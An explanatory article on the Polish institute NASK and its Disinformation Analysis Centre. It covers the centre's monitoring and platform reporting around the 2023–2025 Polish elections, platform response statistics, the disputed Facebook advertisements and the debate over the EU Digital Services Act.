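# NASK's disinformation analysis and its work on Polish elections

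## What is NASK's disinformation centre, and what did NASK do around the 2023 election?

NASK (Naukowa i Akademicka Sieć Komputerowa, or Research and Academic Computer Network) is a Polish state research institute, headquartered in Warsaw, that works on computer networks, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Since January 2022 some of its staff have monitored the internet for disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread to harm the public or make a profit. These analysts now work in the Disinformation Analysis Centre (Ośrodek Analizy Dezinformacji, OAD). They follow what circulates online in and about Poland, study foreign influence campaigns and report content to social media platforms. The centre or its predecessor worked on all four sets of elections held in Poland between October 2023 and June 2025.

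The Ministry of Digital Affairs supervises NASK and is one of its main funders. NASK (2024) reported that public money made up just over 75 per cent of its income in 2023 and that nearly 49 per cent of this public money came from the ministry, which works out to a little over a third of total income. NASK's registry of internet domains brought in more than half of its revenue in 2018 but only 13 per cent in 2023. On the disinformation centre's website, NASK states that the ministry funds the project and that the material there expresses only its authors' views.

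The centre today has four teams, according to NASK's *About the Disinformation Analysis Center*. One checks facts and follows narratives, which are recurring storylines that many separate posts support, such as the claim that officials will annul the election. Another looks for organised campaigns and bot networks, and has written about the operations researchers call Doppelganger, Overload and Storm-1516. The external threats team monitors what Russian, Belarusian and Chinese sources publish about Poland and how it reaches Polish users. A rapid response team works around the clock to assess individual posts, archive them, report them to platforms and handle tips from citizens and institutions. NASK says that in 2025 the centre wrote 385 analyses and reported 46,511 pieces of content and accounts to platforms.

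The centre is easily confused with CSIRT NASK and ABW. CSIRT NASK, which also works under the name CERT Polska, is the institute's computer emergency team. It deals with break-ins, fraudulent websites, malicious software and stolen data, and it registered 103,449 of the 111,660 incidents that Poland's three national teams recorded in 2024, according to gov.pl's *Parasol Wyborczy*, the government's report on the 2025 presidential election. ABW, the Internal Security Agency, is a security service with powers of criminal investigation. The centre works only from open sources, and when its analysts find content that may break the law, they pass it to ABW. The centre would therefore handle a false post about ballot papers, CSIRT NASK would handle a forged email with a virus in it, and ABW would investigate who paid for either. One campaign can involve all three, as happened in the 2023 election.

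### The department before the centre

NASK set up the first, smaller version of the unit in January 2022 as the Counter-Disinformation Department (Dział Przeciwdziałania Dezinformacji) under Mateusz Mrozek. It had one team to prepare data and another for preventive communication. NASK (2023) reported that the department had thirty staff, all working on a project that the Chancellery of the Prime Minister had commissioned on disinformation in Poland.

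According to the annual report for 2023, the department sent the chancellery 247 morning reports and 247 afternoon reports that year, or two for nearly every working day. It also produced 44 weekly reports, 33 analyses of particular problems, and 20 special reports written in response to events or sudden rises in harmful posts. Another 86 reports covered foreign disinformation, which NASK sorted into Chinese, German and Russian. The present centre has dropped Germany from its list of foreign information spaces and added Belarus.

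Most of this output, then, was briefing for the head of government. Work that the public could see came with the election.

### The parliamentary election of October 2023

Poland elected both chambers of parliament on 15 October 2023. Law and Justice (Prawo i Sprawiedliwość, PiS), in power since 2015, was defending its majority, and turnout reached 74.38 per cent, a record for the period since 1989. From July to December the department ran an election project alongside its daily reports. The project's public website was bezpiecznewybory.pl ("safe elections"). Before the vote, the newsletter *PDC News* said that anyone could use the site to report cyber incidents and disinformation connected with the election. CERT Polska, which is part of NASK, took part in the project, and Google, Meta and TikTok joined as outside partners.

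According to NASK, the project received 214 reports of material with "disinformation potential" over the election weekend of 13 to 15 October, and the department's own specialists found 71 further cases. The specialists sent these 71 cases straight to the bodies responsible: the National Electoral Office, the National Electoral Commission, the police and CSIRT GOV, the emergency team that ABW runs for government networks.

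These are small numbers for a country with some 29 million eligible voters. The 214 are tips, apparently from the public, since NASK counts its specialists' finds separately. A tip may be wrong, and several people may report the same post. The figures also don't include what Google, Meta or TikTok did in response, so they measure how much the channel was used but not what effect it had. Comparing the 214 with the 46,511 of 2025 doesn't show whether disinformation grew, because the 2025 figure counts what analysts sent to platforms over a whole year, while the 214 counts tips received over three days.

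Much of the disinformation around the 2023 election concerned the mechanics of voting. In *Safe During Elections*, a NASK guide for voters, Dziąg and Muszyński (2025) recall claims of widespread faults in the ballot papers, which supposedly lacked the mandatory stamp or arrived with the choice already marked. Another claim was that Ukrainian war refugees who spoke no Polish were sitting on electoral commissions. Dziąg and Muszyński respond that only Polish citizens may serve on a commission, and that a foreigner who wants citizenship must first prove a command of Polish and live in the country for at least two years. Russia's full-scale invasion began less than twenty months before the vote, so nobody who fled it could have qualified by that route. They acknowledge that single errors in ballot papers do happen, but it is false to conclude from a missing stamp that someone planned the errors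 from above.

More rumours spread after the count. In a planning note from spring 2024, NASK mentions rumours about ballot papers, vote-buying and organisers transporting people to the polls. It says its staff later used these rumours to design their fact-checking for the next elections.

Rosińska's academic study, *Disinformation on Platform X During the 2023 Polish Election Campaign*, analysed 3,268 posts from X, looking for themes and storylines harmful to state security. The posts came from NASK's own counter-disinformation system, so the study does not give an independent view of NASK's work. The sample can show which stories the department's analysts had picked out, but not how common those stories were on X.

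Election observers from the OSCE, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, were most critical of public television and radio, which in their judgement often presented events in a "manipulative and distorted manner" that favoured the ruling party. On the main public channel, TVP1, the opposition Civic Coalition received 43 per cent of political coverage, and about 80 per cent of that was negative. The reporting form backed by Google, Meta and TikTok could not address bias in broadcasting. The observers also followed 40 accounts of parties and politicians on X and Facebook and found the tone often negative, with frequent personal attacks. Polish law did not explicitly regulate campaigning on the internet, and at least 7.5 million złoty of online spending by third parties was not formally accounted for. *Poland parliamentary elections 2023*, by the OSCE's election office, ODIHR,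 concluded that voters had a real choice but that the ruling party enjoyed a clear advantage through its influence over state resources and public media.

### Free funerals for pensioners

In the best-known incident of the campaign, some Poles received text messages in the last week before the vote that seemed to come from Law and Justice. One urged them to vote for the party and promised, "We will provide funerals for pensioners for free." The Associated Press (2023) reported on 12 October that the party denied ever making such an offer.

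Officials blamed Russia almost at once. On 11 October the Government Plenipotentiary for the Security of Information Space had already warned, in *BEWARE of disinformation campaigns* (2023), of bogus messages sent in the name of political parties, and said their content pointed to Russian inspiration. Stanisław Żaryn, the plenipotentiary, then called the texts part of a Russian operation against the election. On 13 October the National Prosecutor's Office opened an investigation into disinformation on behalf of a foreign intelligence service and gave the case to ABW. ABW wrote in *Śledztwo w sprawie dezinformacji* (2023) that someone had impersonated the party in both texts and emails, and that the method matched hybrid operations by the Russian special services. The agency claimed to have firm leads but did not publish them.

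Łukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity expert consulted by the Associated Press, could not tell whether the texts were disinformation or a bad joke. He thought they were more likely to hurt the party than help it, because a pensioner might read the offer of a free funeral as a hint to die soon.

According to gov.pl, a spam email campaign came before the texts, which repeated its themes. The senders forged their addresses (spoofing) so that the emails appeared to come from Law and Justice's own internet domains. Analysts connected the campaign with UNC1151, a hacking group behind the long-running influence operation Ghostwriter. The emails make it less likely that the texts were a joke, because a prankster with a list of phone numbers would hardly need to send forged party emails first.

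The companies Mandiant and Google judged that the group UNC1151 was very probably linked to the government of Belarus, and other publications also connect it with Russian special services. In its report on 2023, CERT Polska called it the most active state-linked group it had observed that year. Early in 2023 the group spread false stories about military exercises near the Ukrainian border, a terrorist threat and pharmacies running out of potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid after a nuclear accident. Later it sent emails with infected attachments. Most were about the coming election, and at least one posed as a message from an electoral committee. Opening the file usually installed Cobalt Strike, a program that gave the attackers full access to the computer. The group then used material from hijacked mailboxes and infected computers for further disinformation, which continued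 until the vote. It also put false notices on the information screens of several shopping centres, probably through an outside company's display management system. After the election its activity dropped sharply.

That timing suggests that the election was a target, which fits the official account well. However, while the government's report ties the emails to UNC1151, it connects the texts to the emails only through their order and shared themes, and a copycat could have reused the themes. Officials also blamed Russia in October 2023 more firmly than the published evidence supported, since researchers place UNC1151 primarily in Belarus. The most reasonable reading is that UNC1151 ran the email campaign and was probably involved in the texts.

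NASK's emergency team, CSIRT NASK, provided the technical account, and the criminal case went to ABW. In May 2025, CSIRT NASK again saw text messages on partly the same themes, this time in the name of Civic Platform, which had by then replaced Law and Justice in power.

### A new division and the elections of 2024

NASK's leadership changed soon after the government did in December 2023. Radosław Nielek took over as director on 28 December, and on 11 March 2024 Magdalena Wilczyńska became head of the Information Protection Division, which was now responsible for the disinformation work. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the minister of digital affairs, promised that this work would be free of political influence and pressure, according to TVP Info's *Walka z dezinformacją Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji zapowiada zmiany*. But the institute still answered to his ministry and depended on it for much of its funding.

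Wilczyńska had less than four weeks before the first round of local elections on 7 April. According to NASK's planning note, analysts had until then concentrated on false narratives, but in her first month they also began to study the circles that spread them and to trace where the stories came from. They did so because NASK had concluded from 2023 that Russian-inspired messages had moved to the domestic market, where Polish authors repeated them. The method included examining the activity of candidates whom NASK regarded as pro-Russian. This is delicate for a state institute because Polish candidates, unlike foreign bot networks, have a right to take part in a Polish campaign.

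The same note lists tasks to finish before June 2024, including setting up a settled line of communication with the National Electoral Office, the electoral commission, the police and CSIRT GOV, and speeding up cooperation with Meta, Google and TikTok. The four authorities had received the 71 cases in October 2023, and the three companies had been partners in the project. It seems that the contacts existed in 2023 but there was not yet a fixed procedure for using them.

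The Counter-Disinformation Department kept its old name inside the new division. On 21 April, the day of the second round of the local elections, NASK published the department's report on both election weekends. Dziąg and Muszyński describe a social media campaign that month which falsely claimed that ballots across the country would make it impossible to vote for two of the committees. In Częstochowa, internet users concluded from a candidate's surname and her blue and yellow posters that she was Ukrainian. She was a Polish citizen with a Ukrainian husband, and blue and yellow are the city's colours.

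According to TVP Info's *Bezpieczne wybory osłona informacyjna kampanii do PE*, NASK took on what it called the "information shield" of the campaign for the European Parliament election of 9 June 2024, together with CERT Polska, the government's emergency team, the police and the electoral commission. In 2023 the rumours about fraud had been about stamps on ballot papers. By June 2024 they were that voting was just a pastime because the result already existed, and that the servers counting Polish votes were in the Caribbean. Dziąg and Muszyński call this an escalation. The claims did get bolder, but a handful of examples cannot show whether more people saw or believed them.

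One case in June differed from the usual attacks on candidates. A candidate for the European Parliament, who went on to win a seat, said the Parliament had paid for a smear campaign against him. His evidence was a street poll by an online news portal, in which passers-by had praised and criticised various politicians.

Officials later drew on the 2023 and 2024 elections when designing the Election Umbrella (Parasol Wyborczy), the government's programme to protect the 2025 presidential election. By the time monitoring began in January 2025, the Disinformation Analysis Centre was in charge.

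## How does the centre assess content, and do platforms act on its reports?

In early 2025, posts in Polish claimed that the authorities would annul or repeat the coming presidential election if a particular candidate won. Analysts at the Disinformation Analysis Centre may find such a post in their daily monitoring, or a citizen, public institution or security service may send it in through an online form or by email. The centre's own account of its dealings with platforms, *Reakcja platform społecznościowych na zgłoszenia w 2025 roku* (Kaczmarczyk, Popadiak and colleagues, 2026), calls the analysts' finds internal reports and all outside submissions external reports.

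Two analysts then assess the post independently. According to NASK, they consider how accurate it is, what manipulation techniques it uses, who wrote it and how it is spreading. The centre reports a false post to a platform only if it also shows signs of breaking the platform's rules, or Polish or EU law. In the first quarter of 2025, the centre turned down 604 of the 2,015 items it received from outside (30 per cent) because they did not meet this condition. The platform statistics exclude such items.

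If the post passes, the rapid response team archives it and reports it. Platforms don't tell the centre how long a decision will take, so an analyst has to follow each item and send it again if nothing happens. The centre records one of three outcomes:

- **Removed:** the platform permanently deleted the content or the whole account.
- **Moderated:** the platform added a label or note, cut part of a video, or suspended the account.
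- **Rejected:** the platform refused to act, or gave no answer within two weeks.

When content threatens state security, the centre always appeals if the platform allows appeals. The centre repeatedly reported the posts about annulment, but the platforms did nothing.

These categories are coarse. Moderation includes both adding a small note under a post and suspending an account. "Rejected" covers reports that a platform considered and refused, as well as reports it never answered.

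### Methods for studying campaigns

NASK also uses three methods to study narratives and campaigns, because a single post rarely shows who is behind it or whether it is part of something larger.

ABCDE is a checklist of actor, behaviour, content, degree and effect. In the case of the 2023 text messages about free funerals, the actor was unconfirmed, the behaviour was impersonating a party, and the content was the invented promise. The published evidence did not establish the degree, meaning how far the messages spread, or the effect, meaning how they influenced voters. The checklist is useful partly because it exposes such gaps, since analysts can describe a message in great detail and still know nothing about its effect.

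DISARM Red is a catalogue of techniques for running influence operations, from planning through to publication. Analysts use its entries to describe a campaign, which lets them compare it with campaigns in other countries. They would record a fake profile of the prime minister, Donald Tusk, that sends users to a fraudulent investment site as both impersonating a real person and drawing people to an outside website. Because the catalogue describes only methods, finding the same technique in two campaigns doesn't prove that the same people ran both.

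Social network analysis maps accounts as points and each repost or reply as a line between two points. Suppose that 200 accounts repost the same video within a minute and hardly interact with anyone else. They form a tight cluster, which suggests coordination. Party activists can produce a similar pattern, so analysts need other evidence, such as signs of automated posting, before they can call the accounts a bot network. NASK (2026) says the method helps analysts detect and report disinformation actors. It also lets them report hundreds of accounts at once, which greatly affects the statistics.

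### How each platform takes reports

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, gives the centre a special reporting tool that lets staff follow cases and appeal. TikTok's tool has no appeal function, but staff can reach a Polish-speaking contact about important cases. Google takes most reports by email to a Polish contact. It also runs a programme for priority reports of misinformation, but according to the programme's description, Google has no duty to act on them.

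X has the most complicated procedure. Its ordinary reporting form has no category for disinformation, so an analyst must report a false post as something else, such as spam or impersonation, or use a separate form for content that is illegal in the EU. The centre may write to its contacts at X only after filing one of these user reports. Before the 2025 election, X increased these contacts from two people to three and made one responsible solely for election disinformation. The centre can report deepfakes and bot networks by email. Since the third quarter of 2025, it has also had access to X's tool for legal requests, which X provides for police and government officials, among others.

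Telegram, LinkedIn, Discord and Bluesky offer the centre no contact point. Its analysts use the same forms as everyone else.

The table sets these channels beside the 2025 results that Kaczmarczyk and colleagues give for each platform.

| Platform | Main channel | Reports | Removed | Moderated | Rejected |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | User-level report, then contact point | 33,834 | 2% | 91% | 7% |
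| Facebook | Meta's tool, with appeals | 8,515 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| TikTok | TikTok's tool, without appeals | 1,768 | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| YouTube and Google Ads | Email | 1,624 | 9% | under 1% | 91% |
| Instagram | Meta's tool, with appeals | 379 | 27% | 2% | 72% |
| Threads | Meta's tool, with appeals | 222 | 9% | 0% | 91% |
| Telegram, LinkedIn, Discord, Bluesky | Public forms | 48 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

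Another 121 reports went to other services, such as Reddit and Twitch.

A better reporting tool doesn't reliably lead to more removals. TikTok removed the largest share of what the centre reported, although its tool allows no appeals. Threads uses the same Meta tool as Facebook and rejected nearly everything. The kind of content probably matters more. In the first quarter, the centre sent TikTok 105 reports about offers of a fake version of mObywatel, the government's digital identity app, and TikTok removed 93 of these. A forged identity app is an easy case, but Discord took no action on any of the 13 channels that the centre reported for the same offer.

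### What the 2025 results mean

Platforms appear to have acted on four in five of the 46,511 items that the centre reported in 2025. They removed 5,572 (12 per cent), moderated 31,638 (68 per cent) and rejected the reports on the other 9,301 (20 per cent).

That impression comes almost entirely from X, which accounted for 30,731 of the 31,638 moderated items. Most of these were suspended accounts from bot networks, including the Overload and Undercut campaigns. X rejected 2,441 of the 33,834 reports it received from the centre, while the other platforms together rejected 6,860 of 12,677, or 54 per cent.

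X was no more likely to act on reports when it received fewer of them. In the first quarter, before the mass reporting of accounts began, it rejected 168 of 340 reports (49 per cent).

Platforms rejected 6,789 of the 9,495 reports that came from the public, about 72 per cent, but only 7 per cent of the reports of what the centre found itself. The centre passes on both kinds, so the gap doesn't show that platforms distrust the public. Its own staff found the overwhelming majority of the bot accounts, whereas citizens tend to send in posts and profiles they happen to see.

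Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, has used the figures selectively. Money.pl's *Wicepremier nie gryzie się w język. Ujawnił, co robią internetowi giganci* (2026) quotes him as saying that platforms reacted to only 12 per cent of some 45,000 reports in 2025. That figure covers only content the platforms removed and leaves out all the accounts they suspended, although suspending a bot network is also a reaction.

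It is harder to establish whether platforms were wrong to reject the rest, because NASK judged both the content and the platforms' response. Some outside evidence supports its complaint that companies apply their own rules poorly. Euronews (2026) reported that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned the platform's decision in 70 per cent of 1,400 cases about alleged hate speech left online. But these were only cases that someone had disputed, and they concerned hate speech rather than disinformation. Platforms also contest NASK's judgement at times. TikTok said that another of the centre's studies, about TikTok's algorithm and China, contained "substantive errors", according to Press.pl's *TikTok składa wyjaśnienia do badania NASK*.

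### Reports about the election

In the first quarter of 2025, the centre sent platforms 168 reports about the presidential election. The platforms acted on 12, removing eight items and moderating four. 108 of the reports concerned false information, which Kaczmarczyk and colleagues describe as easy to verify. Platforms acted on four of these.

Yet official figures also show that by the end of April platforms had blocked 169 of 176 accounts impersonating candidates. The two figures are compatible because only five of the 168 reports concerned impersonation, so nearly all of the 176 accounts must have come later or belonged to a separate count. Impersonation is also easier to judge. A moderator can establish that an account is fake without knowing much about Poland, but to assess a claim that the authorities plan to annul the vote, they need to understand Polish electoral law and decide whether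 the author is lying, guessing or expressing an opinion.

The same difference appears outside the election. In the first quarter, platforms removed or moderated 62 per cent of all reported impersonation, 24 per cent of false information and 17 per cent of manipulation. The centre uses "manipulation" to mean content that misleads without necessarily being false.

In the second quarter, which included both rounds of voting, the number of election reports rose to 3,812 and platforms acted on 920 of them, or 24 per cent. But 2,656 reports that quarter concerned electoral silence, the legal ban on campaigning on election day and in the 24 hours before it. Platforms rejected 86 per cent of these. That isn't surprising, since a global company's rules are unlikely to cover a post that may be true, polite and legal two days earlier. If the 3,812 include all the silence cases, as seems likely, platforms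 acted on 560 of the other 1,156 election reports, or 48 per cent. This is a much higher share than in the first quarter, though the mix of content may also have changed.

### The first half of 2026

The results were far worse in the first half of 2026, when the centre made more than 65,000 reports, more than in all of 2025. Platforms removed 4,400 items (7 per cent), moderated 11,300 (17 per cent) and left about 49,500 (76 per cent) without a response, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Platformy społecznościowe ignorują dezinformację. Polska szykuje milionowe kary* (2026). The newspaper said the unanswered share was four times that of a year earlier, which is correct for 2025 as a whole. Compared with the first half of 2025, when platforms rejected 24 per cent, the share roughly tripled.

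X again accounts for most of the change. It rejected 79 per cent of the centre's reports, up from 7 per cent in 2025 (Bliźniuk, 2026, *NASK prześwietlił social media. Raport pokazuje, że jest gorzej niż myślicie*). If the other platforms behaved as they did in 2025, X's estimated share of all reports was nearly nine in ten, up from 73 per cent. Whatever the exact share, its growth could not explain the change, because X's own rejection rate rose elevenfold.

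Two explanations are plausible. X may have become less willing to suspend accounts, or the centre may have sent it fewer reports of obvious bots and more of individual posts, which X had often rejected in early 2025. The published totals can't distinguish between these explanations. A change of definition is less likely, since the three outcomes are the same as before and neither Rzeczpospolita nor Bliźniuk mentions a new way of counting. As in 2025, platforms removed most of the reported impersonation (nearly 77 per cent) but rejected most reports about false information (over 85 per cent).

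### The Digital Services Act and the free-speech objection

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on the duties of online platforms. It requires them to let people report illegal content, give reasons when they restrict a post and handle complaints. The DSA doesn't make false statements illegal. Each member state must appoint a Digital Services Coordinator, which can name expert organisations as "trusted flaggers". Platforms must give priority to trusted flaggers' reports of illegal content.

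NASK could not have received trusted flagger status from a Polish authority during the 2025 campaign, because Poland had no coordinator in the run-up to the vote. This left enforcement against the largest platforms to the European Commission alone, as CEE Digital Democracy Watch, a civil society group, pointed out. NASK's description of the centre mentions membership of the EU's Rapid Alert System, through which governments share warnings about disinformation, but not trusted flagger status. The centre's contact points depend on arrangements with each company.

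The government has twice tried to pass a law implementing parts of the DSA. President Karol Nawrocki vetoed the first version in January 2026 and the second on 13 November. The second would have allowed officials to have illegal content blocked, including hate speech, according to Money.pl's *Znów weto. Nawrocki odrzuca ustawę ws. blokowania nielegalnych treści w internecie* (2026). Nawrocki said "the spectre of the official-censor" had returned, according to wPolityce.pl's *Kluczowa decyzja prezydenta! Zawetował tę ustawę* (2026). He also thought the state already had the means to protect the public, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Prezydent podpisał sześć ustaw, jedną zawetował* (2026).

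Nawrocki objected to officials blocking content. The centre does not block content, but a similar objection applies to its reports, because they allow a state body to flag lawful speech that appears to break a company's rules. Some of the YouTube videos it reported are hard to connect with national security, such as those promoting a flat Earth or showing self-proclaimed clairvoyants predicting war. During an election, the centre may also report posts by opponents of the government that funds it.

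Platforms decide whether to act on the centre's reports, and the 2025 figures suggest that they feel little pressure to comply. YouTube kept the flat Earth videos, and Google as a whole rejected 91 per cent of reports. But this discretion is a safeguard only if platforms are free to refuse. On 21 October 2026, the day before a parliamentary vote on the second DSA bill, Gawkowski presented the new NASK figures and warned that failure to react could bring fines of tens of millions of złoty or euros. Spider's Web's *Minister straszy wyłączaniem platform. Szkoda, że skończy się na słowach* (2026) doubted that anything would follow, since little had come of his earlier announcements. If fines did follow, a company would have good reason to delete lawful posts whenever the centre asked.

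Polish opinion seems to lie between the minister's position and the president's. Michał Boni, who heads the Digital Poland Foundation, said in the foundation's *Disinformation has become a test of the resilience of the state* (2026) that Poles want false content blocked, but mainly by platforms and with fewer powers for the government. People whose posts a platform removes can also appeal to a dispute body under the DSA. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Raport dotyczący przejrzystości* (2026). It does not cover X, which received almost three quarters of the NASK centre's reports in 2025.

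## What did NASK find in the 2025 presidential election, and what was disputed?

Poland elected a president in two rounds, on 18 May and 1 June 2025. Thirteen candidates stood. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, narrowly won the run-off against Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw and candidate of the governing Civic Coalition. Sławomir Mentzen of the right-wing Confederation was eliminated in the first round.

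On 28 January, Gawkowski and the interior minister, Tomasz Siemoniak, told a press conference that the Russian services planned to influence the campaign. The following month their ministries launched the Election Umbrella to protect computer systems, counter disinformation and provide training. The Disinformation Analysis Centre was responsible for the campaign's "information shield". Its analysts watched more than 3,000 websites and social media accounts and taught campaign staff, local officials and diplomats to recognise disinformation. Eight candidates' committees each had a chat channel with the centre and CSIRT NASK on a secure messenger. Officials, security services and platforms met regularly in what the ministry called a "war room".

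The fullest account of this is the government's report on gov.pl, so the ministry in charge of the programme also assessed it. NASK's website lists the report under 5 March 2025, before the election. That date must be wrong, because the report covers both rounds and mentions a prosecutors' investigation that began on 9 June.

### What the centre counted

Between 1 January and 2 June, the centre handled about 27,500 reports of possible incidents and judged some 23,700 of them valid. About 16,000 concerned accounts that analysts had identified as coordinated and inauthentic, and only 3,836 of the valid reports counted as election-related. Seven in ten of those came from the two voting weekends, when people mostly reported breaches of electoral silence, such as photographs of marked ballot papers.

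| Election reports | Received from outside | Of these, valid and sent to platforms | Found by the centre |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-round weekend (16–18 May) | 2,022 | 1,114 | 211 |
| Second-round weekend (30 May–2 June) | 3,071 | 1,234 | 148 |
| Whole period (1 January–2 June) | 5,105 | 2,785 | 1,051 |

These figures are inconsistent. If people sent in 5,093 reports over the two weekends, only 12 arrived in the rest of the five months. Yet the centre supposedly sent platforms 437 valid outside reports in that time. The staff may have counted posts in one column and messages from the public in another, or removed duplicates from only some of the totals.

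According to ODIHR (2025), NASK told the OSCE's election observers that it had found 3,955 valid cases, 119 more than the government's 3,836. The government's figure leaves out valid reports from the public about content outside social media, which could explain the difference. The government rounds the total number of valid reports from the public to 2,900, and the two counts agree if the exact number was 2,904.

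The government's conclusions are much harder to accept where they equate the 16,000 inauthentic accounts with 17 per cent of all conversations about the election on the main platforms, without explaining how anyone measured this. The centre classed only 1,051 of its own finds as election-related, so it must have put nearly all of these accounts in another category. Most of the 16,000 belonged to an English-language campaign.

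### The "Romanian variant" and other narratives

In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of manipulation in favour of the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu, who had come first. The authorities later barred him from the repeat election. Polish posts about a "Romanian variant" claimed that the Polish government would also annul the vote and arrest candidates it disliked. Some added that ABW was already in touch with the Romanian services about it.

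People who believed this story could take any official warning of foreign interference as preparation for annulling the vote. But if officials had stayed silent, they would have left voters uninformed about real interference campaigns.

According to gov.pl, other common narratives were that the EU would interfere through its "European Democracy Shield", that large numbers of Ukrainians would receive Polish citizenship and voting rights, that certain candidates were mentally unstable or addicted to drugs, that terrorists would attack during the vote, and that the election date had changed. Migration came up repeatedly. Zadroga (2025), who edits the fact-checking site FakeNews.pl, traces its emotional force in Poland especially to the crisis on the Belarusian border that began in 2021.

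Rumours of fraud had the clearest practical effect. Polish voters who will be away from home can get a certificate that lets them vote at any polling station, and posts claimed that people would use these certificates to vote several times. The Election Control Movement (Ruch Kontroli Wyborów), a Polish association, offered an app that supposedly showed whether a certificate had already been used, and some politicians promoted the initiative. In the Kraków area, a deputy chair of a polling station commission relied on the app, and two people with valid certificates were refused ballots. Something similar happened in the Warsaw area. Election commissioners dismissed those responsible.

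The centre also followed how foreign sources covered the election. Russian sources presented Poland as a puppet of NATO and a false democracy in which pro-war elites from both main parties controlled the vote. They treated radical, anti-Ukrainian views as the only patriotic choice. Belarusian sources described the election as chaotic and directed from abroad, and played on fears of civil war, which made the Belarusian regime look stable by comparison. The analysts saw no direct Chinese attempt to influence the result, but Chinese state media repeated Russian storylines, mainly to tell audiences at home that democracy leads to division.

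The government gives no figures for how many Poles saw any of this. It notes that the story that Polish democracy was a sham matched what Russian and Belarusian sources were publishing. But the match doesn't show where the story came from, and Polish politicians and activists had their own reasons to cast doubt on the election.

### Bots, local pages and text messages

The government describes eight influence operations, labelled A to H, and mostly omits the names of those involved. Four of the operations (B, C, D and F) relied on AI-generated or AI-altered material.

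Operation A was the largest by number of accounts. In early April, the centre uncovered a network of bots, mainly on X, that was spreading false warnings of terrorist attacks in Poland on 18 May. Selected accounts published just over 100 posts and videos, which the bots then amplified. Some posts contained QR codes and puzzles, which the analysts believe were meant to waste researchers' and journalists' time. The centre says its work led to more than 15,000 accounts being neutralised. It also found that the operation was aimed at English speakers and saw no sign of the material moving into Polish.

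The description closely resembles Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned campaign. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that one Overload story accused Ukrainian refugees of planning attacks on the election. The story got over 654,000 views on X but fewer than 5,800 interactions, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia-linked disinfo campaign stokes anti-Ukrainian sentiment in Poland before June 1 vote*. That is less than one interaction per hundred views, and some of the views and interactions may have come from bots. Removing 15,000 accounts was worthwhile, but it probably did more to protect Poland's image abroad than to protect Polish voters.

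Military counterintelligence, not NASK, identified another network on X, made up of several hundred inauthentic accounts that became active in March or April. It passed the information to NASK and the ministries. The government has said little about what these accounts posted or who ran them.

Operation E worked on a much smaller scale and in Polish. Many towns have a "Spotted" page on Facebook, where residents share local notices. One such page published an invented post that drew a lot of attention, then edited it to add a graphic urging people to vote for a particular candidate. More than ten other pages around the country did the same with the same post. An edited post keeps its likes, comments and shares, so people who reacted to the original seem to have endorsed a message they never saw. After a citizen reported the first page, the centre examined 12 such pages, linked them to specific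 people and businesses, and gave the material to ABW.

On 28 May, the centre reported what it considered a possible foreign influence operation by the Polish profile of a well-known international organisation (operation H). The profile supported one candidate and attacked another in posts and graphics. Some media wrote that it had bought advertisements, but the centre found none. Facebook acted on the report and X did not. The centre objected to who published the material, rather than to false content. Under the Election Code, only election committees and voters may campaign, although since 2018 the law has set no penalty for others who do.

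On the evening of 14 May, people began receiving fake texts that appeared to come from Civic Platform, the main party in the Civic Coalition. Another committee reported them the next day through its chat channel, and Trzaskowski's committee confirmed it had not sent them. CSIRT NASK then prepared a template that let phone companies block the messages. It received 144 reports about fake texts around the first round and 15 around the second, when another wave began on 28 May. The government does not attribute these texts to anyone.

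### The Facebook advertisements

On 14 May, four days before the first round, NASK announced it had found political advertisements on Facebook that might have been funded from abroad. The accounts behind them had spent more in seven days than any election committee. NASK added that the advertisements might be a provocation meant to harm the candidate they seemed to support, according to Radio Kraków's *NASK zawiadamia Agencję Bezpieczeństwa Wewnętrznego*.

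The statement named Trzaskowski, Nawrocki and Mentzen as the candidates concerned, but did not specify which of them the advertisements favoured. The omission caused immediate confusion. Polskie Radio's *Poland probes foreign‑funded Facebook ads ahead of vote* (2025) listed Trzaskowski among the candidates under attack, although the advertisements promoted him and attacked the other two.

The advertisements came from two new Facebook pages, Wiesz Jak Nie Jest ("You Know How It Is Not") and Stół Dorosłych ("The Adults' Table"). Using Facebook's public advertising library, ODIHR calculated that between 16 April and 14 May the first page spent 321,484 złoty on 104 advertisements and the second spent 165,958 złoty on 32. Together they spent about 487,000 złoty, compared with 289,000 by Nawrocki's committee and 227,000 by Trzaskowski's. The government and the Batory Foundation's *Obraz kampanii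 wyborczej w mediach społecznościowych* (2025) both count 135 advertisements rather than 136. The Batory paper also reports more than 30 million views, which is more than the whole electorate, so many people must have seen the advertisements repeatedly.

The centre based its case for foreign involvement on internet domains, which its analysts used to trace connections from the campaign to people and companies in other countries. On the evening of 9 May, the analysts learned that an influencer had received a suspicious offer of paid work. A foundation was recruiting influencers to talk about socially sensitive topics before the election, though it denied any political purpose. The analysts made anonymous enquiries and found that some of the foreign people and companies involved in this project were also connected with the Facebook pages.

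Journalists at the news site wp.pl went further, linking the advertisements to Akcja Demokracja, a liberal Polish foundation, and to Estratos, a company with Austrian and Hungarian ties that runs digital campaigns for progressive causes, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish cybersecurity agency took weeks to probe Facebook attack ads* (2025). Estratos told wp.pl that its main investor was the American firm Higher Ground Labs and that a non-governmental client in Poland had paid for the advertisements.

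Meta denied that there had been foreign meddling. It said the administrators had run the campaign from Poland and had verified this through a phone number, an identity document and their device's location. The government replied that a foreign actor could pass such checks. Nazari, Andre and colleagues (2025) assessed the election in *Polish Election Country Report 2025* for FIMI-ISAC, a network of organisations that study foreign information manipulation and interference. This independent report also criticised Meta for doing too little to establish who its advertisers are, but it placed covert advertising campaigns among "unattributed or unaffiliated" operations, separate from those it connected with Russia and Belarus.

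Meta and NASK may both have been partly right, since a person in Warsaw can launch a campaign that a company in Vienna designed. If Estratos told the truth, the open question is where its Polish client got the money, which can't be determined from a phone number or a domain record.

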